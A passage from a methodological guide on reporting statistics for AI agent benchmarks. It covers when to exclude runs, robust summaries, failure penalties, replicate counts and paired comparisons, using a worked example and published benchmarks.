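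Replacing runs can also change the test conditions. In the earlier version, some interrupted runs resumed where they had stopped, with a new eight-hour limit. Of the 91 such runs in one snapshot, 10 took more than eight hours in total. The median was 2.9 hours, so the extra time probably had little effect on the average.

When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, they excluded a similar share of runs, roughly 27%, by keeping only those that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. Such a rule is easy to apply without looking at scores, but it may also exclude crashes that the agent caused. If 60% of the remaining runs had passed, the pass rate for all runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how many of the excluded runs would have passed. It would be close to 60% if the excluded runs were like the others, which is more plausible if they ended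 in login errors than if they crashed halfway through a task.

Runs that timed out were kept and graded on whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of them passed. More than half of all failed runs were timeouts, so dropping timeouts would have removed most of the failures and few of the successes. At the standard time limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but extending the limit to 32 times its length closed most of the gap. The time limit is therefore part of what the score measures, and a run that exceeds it is a valid result.

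Even a few exclusions can matter if they are concentrated in one condition. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran two coding agents in 144 configurations, once each, to learn what additional reasoning effort achieves. In half of the runs, the agent had to write a simulator of people playing a word game. The study kept each of these runs only if at least 90% of its simulated games obeyed the rules. Four runs failed this check, two from each agent. All four were among the 36 runs in one of the study's four conditions, where the agent had to reproduce how players move from one word to the next.

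The fact that all four exclusions fell in one condition is not strong evidence that this condition was harder. The check applied only to the 72 simulator runs, split into two conditions of 36, and four random exclusions would all fall in the same condition about 11% of the time. The cause of the exclusions is more important, because the agents wrote the faulty simulators and the exclusions are therefore agent failures. In the worst case, an agent working at maximum effort submitted a simulator that failed almost completely, although its own check had reported success. Among the remaining runs in this condition, scores tended to improve with effort, but that trend does not account for the risk of producing nothing usable. He and colleagues state that their conclusions apply only to the 140 valid runs.

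### Alternatives to exclusion

An evaluator can limit the influence of extreme runs without deciding which ones to delete. The median uses the middle score. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the runs from each end and averages the rest. The interquartile mean is a trimmed mean that drops a quarter from each end.

| Summary of the five submitted models | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 4.20 |
| Median | 3.1 |
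| Trimmed mean (lowest and highest score dropped) | 3.13 |
| Interquartile mean | 3.13 |
| Failure rate, and mean of the other runs | 1 in 5, and 3.05 |

An advantage of the median and the trimmed means is that the evaluator can choose them in advance and apply them to every agent in the same way. They are good estimates of the error of a typical run, but they hide occasional very bad runs. If replicate 5 had scored 3.4 instead of 8.8, the median and both trimmed means would have been the same as in the table. When data have outliers, Krishnamachari recommends reporting the median, the interquartile range (here 3.0 to 3.3) and tail percentiles beside the mean. Five runs are too few for a useful tail percentile, so the evaluator can list all five scores instead.

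The median is also no more certain than the mean here. Any resample that contains the 8.8 at least three times has 8.8 as its median, so the median's percentile interval runs from 2.8 to 8.8.

*Accelerate Bench* shows how much a median can change a ranking. In its earlier version, Liu and colleagues took the median of three runs on each task for eight agents, then averaged over tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 19.9% this way, compared with 17.8% for the mean of its three runs, and Hy3 scored 9.8%, compared with 11.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher three-run mean than GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but a lower reported score than either. The median gives an agent no credit for succeeding on a task once in three attempts but full credit for succeeding twice.

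Reporting a failure rate beside the score of the other runs shows both how often an agent fails and how well it does otherwise. This requires the evaluator to define failure before the runs, for example as no submission or an error above 5. The failure rate is very uncertain with few runs. For one failure in five, the standard exact 95% interval for the true rate is 0.5% to 72%. The two numbers also do not rank the agents when one fails less often but the other does better when it succeeds.

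A fixed penalty combines them into one number. Suppose replicate 5 had crashed without submitting anything and so had no error score. The mean would be 4.44 with a penalty of 10 and 6.44 with a penalty of 20. The choice of penalty can decide a comparison. This agent would beat one that never fails and averages 4.0 only if the penalty were below 7.8.

The best penalty for a failed run is the error of whatever the user would use instead. In *Accelerate Bench*, a failed program scores zero, the same as a correct program that is no faster. This is reasonable because the user still has the original program. For a predictive model, the fallback might be an existing model or a constant prediction, and the evaluator can measure its error on the same cases. Zeng and colleagues give a zero when the agent ends a run before the important report arrives. They acknowledge that this score doesn't distinguish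 stopping too early from responding badly.

When fewer than half of the runs fail, the evaluator can include the failures in a median by ranking each one as worse than any score, without choosing a penalty value. If replicate 5 had crashed, the median would still be 3.1.

In the agent example, the mean of all five runs estimates the error a user should expect on average. Readers can see why it is so high from the failure rate and the mean of the other runs. The median alone would be a poor choice for a scientific user who cares about large errors.

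### When exclusion is justified

An evaluator can justify excluding a run when its log shows a cause outside the agent, such as an outage, that would have invalidated the run regardless of its score. The evaluator should set the exclusion rule before any run is scored and apply it to every run, including those with good scores. If possible, the person or program that classifies the runs should not see the scores or know which agent made them. The evaluator then replaces each excluded run with a single new run and counts the new score even if it is worse.

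An evaluator who discovers a fault only after seeing the scores can still exclude the affected runs, but should check all the other runs for the same fault and report the result with and without the exclusions. Failed or outlying runs with no clear cause should stay in the main analysis, and the evaluator should also report a second result that excludes them.

Replicate 5 does not qualify for exclusion, because the agent chose and submitted the model that scored 8.8. It would qualify if the log showed that the harness had saved the wrong file after the agent submitted its earlier, better model. The evaluator would then have to check the other four runs for the same error, because their scores of about 3 could also belong to models the agent had not submitted.

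## A complete report, worked through on one example

Scientific agent benchmarks now often run each agent several times. They combine the runs in different ways, so their headline numbers estimate different quantities.

### What scientific benchmarks report

In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 146 problems from spatial biology, which measures gene activity at different places in a tissue. They ran each agent three times on every problem, averaged the three pass-or-fail results, and computed a t interval from the 146 averages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4%, with an interval of 31.3% to 45.4%. The score estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds on a new problem of the same kind.

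The interval assumes the problems are independent, but 43 of them use ovary samples measured with the same technology. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents experiment in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics, then submit an explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. Each agent gets five runs per world. The average explanation scores come with bootstrapped standard errors from 5,000 resamples. The description of the experiments does not include the resampling unit, which could be the run or the world. Resampling runs within each world would capture only the variation between runs, while resampling worlds would also capture the variation between worlds.

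Wiemann and colleagues also report pass@k for the worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds with one attempt and 50.0% with five. They calculated these figures by drawing k of the five runs at random, 1,000 times. They give a standard error of 0.3 points for one attempt, which is roughly the error from the limited number of random draws. The uncertainty about new worlds is much larger, about 6 to 8 points. They give no standard error for five attempts, because there is only one way to draw all five runs, but passing 11 of 22 worlds implies a standard error of about 11 points for new worlds.

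*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran each agent three times on each of 102 programming tasks taken from 44 scientific papers. Its main results use only the best of the three runs, chosen by whether the program succeeded, then by whether it ran without errors, then by its similarity to a reference program, and finally by its cost. The success rate is therefore pass@3, and the choice of run is oracle selection, since a user would not have the reference answers.

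Chen and colleagues state that agents get three attempts, and they report the averages over all runs in an appendix. These averages are much lower than the best-of-three scores. The best agent in the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a self-debugging harness, solved 32.4% of tasks by the best-of-three rule and 22.9% on average. When the agents also received expert advice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 both averaged 27.8%, but their best-of-three scores were 34.3% for Claude and 41.2% for o1. Chen and colleagues list o1 for reference only, because its settings differed. The published cost also covers only the selected run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet without expert advice, it is $0.057 per task, while three average runs cost about $0.20.

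On Princeton University's public leaderboard for these tasks, also called *ScienceAgentBench*, the "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores across an agent's runs. This range tends to widen as runs are added, whereas a confidence interval for an average narrows. If each run is equally likely to fall above or below the typical score, the range of two runs contains that score half the time, and the range of five runs contains it 94% of the time. In April 2026, all 19 entries listed a single run, so none had a range. The top two scores were 33.3% and 30.4%, a difference of three tasks.

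| Benchmark report | How it combines runs | What the main number estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Workman and colleagues | Average of three per problem | Success rate of one attempt on new problems |
| Wiemann and colleagues | Average of five per world, and pass@k | Average explanation score, and the chance of at least one pass in k attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Best of three per task | Chance of at least one success in three attempts |
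| Princeton leaderboard | One run per agent | Success rate of one attempt on these 102 tasks |

### How many replicates to run

The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on how much their runs vary and on the smallest difference that matters. In the agent example, the best steps' fresh-set scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. By the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use, detecting a difference of 0.3 between two agents that vary this much, with 80% power, takes about 7 runs of each. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 63. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which overstates power when there are few runs. A t test has about 73% power to detect a difference of 0.3 with 7 runs of each agent, and about 80% with 8.

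The standard deviation is itself uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, five runs with a standard deviation of 0.20 are compatible with a true value from 0.12 to 0.57. Detecting a difference of 0.3 could therefore take from 3 to 58 runs of each agent.

The choice of target quantity matters even more. The submitted models' scores have a large standard deviation, 2.58, because one of them is 8.8. With that value, the same formula gives nearly 1,160 runs of each agent to detect a difference of 0.3, and more than 100 to detect a difference of 1. These figures are rough because the scores are far from normal, but five runs are clearly too few to compare agents that occasionally fail this badly.

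The number of runs needed to detect a difference between methods also varies widely across published comparisons. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins that nine papers reported for methods of improving agents automatically, then calculated how many runs of each method would detect them. Detecting the median margin, 3.4 points, takes 5 runs on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Detecting a margin of 1.2 points takes 33 runs on the spreadsheet benchmark and 181 on Terminal-Bench.

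On the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling apart two agents that use the same language model would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. When they compared averages of three runs, the weaker pairing of agent and model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They chose which performance gaps to analyze after seeing the results, and they advise basing the number of runs on the smallest gap that would change a decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same advice.

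A user who wants one good model needs far fewer runs than an evaluator who wants a ranking, and three can be enough. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated a user who makes three attempts, rejects any that break the data rules, and keeps the one with the best score on a separate evaluation set. This raised the median AUC on hidden flights by 0.0081 over a single attempt, with an interval of 0.0063 to 0.0098.

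### When more tasks help more than more runs

As shown earlier, the variance of the average over N tasks with k runs each is (B + W/k)/N, where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of one task. Doubling the number of tasks halves this variance. More runs per task reduce only the W/k term, so they help little when B is much larger than W.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both variances for 16 language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Even unlimited runs per problem would therefore narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%.

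Repetition helps more when success is less predictable. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes W twice as large as B. Two runs per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested wrote a single answer at a low temperature, and agents that take many steps may vary more from run to run.

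New tasks can also be expensive to write and check. If a task costs c(task) to create and c(run) to run once, the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for the money is

√( (W × c(task)) / (B × c(run)) ).

With the median variances Zhou and colleagues found, this is 0.53 × √(c(task)/c(run)). A task that costs 100 times as much as a run justifies about five runs. They recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per task, which is enough to estimate B and W, and spending the rest of the budget on tasks.

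Adding runs is the better choice when the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of tasks, for example when a company checks whether an update has made its agent worse at the tasks the company uses it for. The variance between tasks then doesn't count as uncertainty, and only W/(Nk) remains.

The agent example has a single task, but the same issue applies to its 100 fresh cases. Under the earlier assumptions, the best steps' average of 3.00 has a standard error of about 0.39 when we account for variation across new cases as well as new runs. Increasing the runs from five to ten would leave the standard error at about 0.39, while increasing the cases from 100 to 400 would reduce it to about 0.21.

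### Comparing two agents

Two agents can differ even when their intervals overlap, so the common practice of treating overlap as evidence of no difference misses real differences. Suppose a second agent also makes five runs on the example task, and its best steps average 2.70 on the same fresh cases, with the same standard deviation of 0.20. The t intervals overlap, at 2.75 to 3.25 for the first agent and 2.45 to 2.95 for the second. But the interval for the difference of 0.30 is 0.01 to 0.59, which excludes zero.

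The rule that two intervals must not overlap is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, although chance errors in independent averages partly cancel. With equal standard errors and large samples, two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level when they are 2.8 standard errors apart.

When both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should also pair the results by task, as Jiang and colleagues did with their bugs, so that the difficulty the agents share cancels out. If the two agents' task scores have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

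√( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B) ).

In the harness comparison by Workman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness (31.3% to 45.4%) and 48.1% in Claude Code (40.9% to 55.3%), so the intervals overlap. The interval for the difference of 9.7 points depends on how strongly the problem scores are correlated between the two harnesses. If they were independent, it would be −0.4 to 19.8. If the correlation were 0.5, it would be 2.6 to 16.9, and the evidence for a real difference would be much stronger.

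For each pair of models, Miller recommends publishing the difference in scores, its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark of Earth-science questions, publishes intervals for paired differences. For example, it reports a gap of 0.193 in tool-use score between two models, with an interval of 0.172 to 0.214.

Test cases can be paired across agents, but replicates of a single task cannot, because the first run of one agent has no connection to the first run of another. In the agent example, the evaluator would draw one set of cases for both agents in each bootstrap resample, draw runs separately for each agent, and subtract the two averages. The resulting interval would account for variation across both cases and runs, whereas the interval of 0.01 to 0.59 accounts only for variation across runs.

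### One line, then the full report

A headline for the example might read:

> The agent's best step reached a 95th-percentile error of 2.20 (95% interval 2.08 to 2.32).

The arithmetic is correct, but the models the agent submitted had an average error of 4.20 on fresh cases. The headline figure would not change if the evaluator left out replicate 5, because the other four selection-set scores also average 2.20.

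A full report of the same five runs could read as follows:

> - **Target quantity:** The main result estimates the 95th-percentile absolute error, on new cases, of the model that the agent submits. A second result estimates this error for a user who chooses among the agent's models using 100 cases with known answers.
> - **Runs:** The agent made five independent runs of 20 steps each, with the same model, harness and time limit. It saw no scores from the selection set or the fresh set.
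> - **Final step (main result):** The submitted models scored 3.0, 3.1, 2.8, 3.3 and 8.8 on 100 fresh cases, with a mean of 4.20. The t interval is 1.00 to 7.40, which is unreliable because of the extreme score. One run in five exceeded 5, the failure limit set in advance.
> - **Best step (second result):** In each run, the evaluator chose the step with the smallest 95th percentile on 100 selection cases. The chosen steps scored 2.1, 2.3, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2 on those cases (mean 2.20), and 2.9, 3.2, 2.7, 3.1 and 3.1 on the fresh cases (mean 3.00, t interval 2.75 to 3.25).
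> - **Intervals:** The intervals treat each run as one observation and keep the fresh cases fixed. Allowing for new cases would widen the interval around 3.00 to roughly 2.2 to 3.8. All percentiles are type 7.
> - **Exclusions:** The results include all five runs. The log of run 5 shows no infrastructure fault, and the agent submitted the model that scored 8.8. Without that run, the main result would be 3.05 (2.72 to 3.38) and the second would be 2.98.

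Leaving out any of these items invites a particular mistake:

| Missing item | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Someone who uses the agent's output unchanged can expect an error of about 3.00, when the average is 4.20. |
| Selection rule and selection set | The agent found its own best step, or a user with 20 known answers could choose as well as one with 100. |
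| Steps per run | An agent that reports a lower error builds better models, when it may only have had more steps to choose from. |
| Individual run scores | A typical submitted model has an error near 4.20, when four are close to 3 and one is 8.8. |
| Fresh-set result | The chosen steps have an error of 2.20 on new cases, when they average 3.00. |
| Final-step result | The agent reliably submits a model about as good as its best one. |
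| Interval type and resampling unit | The average would stay between 2.75 and 3.25 on a different set of cases. |
| Exclusions and their reasons | If the evaluator had dropped replicate 5 without saying so, the agent would seem never to fail. |
| Results with and without exclusions | The main result does not depend on any single run, when one run raises it from 3.05 to 4.20. |

The report should also distinguish the number of independent units from the number of measurements, as *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends for experiments with repeated measurements. Scoring 20 steps on 100 selection cases in each of five runs produces 10,000 error values, but they come from only five independent runs and 100 cases.

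### When only one to three runs are affordable

An evaluator with one to three runs should publish every score. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, a review of how scientists present small samples, recommends showing the full data because summary statistics mean little without enough data. *A guide to open science practices for animal research* adds that error bars may not be meaningful for very small samples.

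The first three submitted models in the example scored 3.0, 3.1 and 2.8. Their t interval is narrow, at 2.59 to 3.35, but three runs can miss an occasional bad failure. If one run in five fails badly, there is a 51% chance that three runs include no such failure, compared with 80% for a single run. The evaluator should therefore report that three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

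A ranking should not depend on differences between agents that are too small to detect reliably with the number of runs available. Even if the evaluator knew that the run-to-run standard deviation was 0.20, one run of each agent would have 80% power only for differences of about 0.8 or more, and three runs of each only for differences of about 0.46 or more.

If the benchmark has many tasks, you can still run each task once and resample the tasks to estimate how much the score would vary on new tasks, but not how much it would vary between repeat runs on the same tasks. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune machine-learning models, ran open-weight agents with three seeds but commercial agents only once, and warns that the intervals for the commercial agents do not measure variation between repeat runs.

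Another option is to repeat runs for only some of the agents. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, reports bootstrap intervals over tasks for every model and the results of three full runs for two representative models. This requires fewer runs than repeating every model and still gives some idea of the run-to-run variation, but the other models may vary more or less than those two.

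An evaluator with a small budget should also decide in advance which step to score, normally the submitted one, so that all the test cases can be used to measure the result. If there are two or three runs, the main result should be their average, and the best run, if reported, should be labeled as the best.
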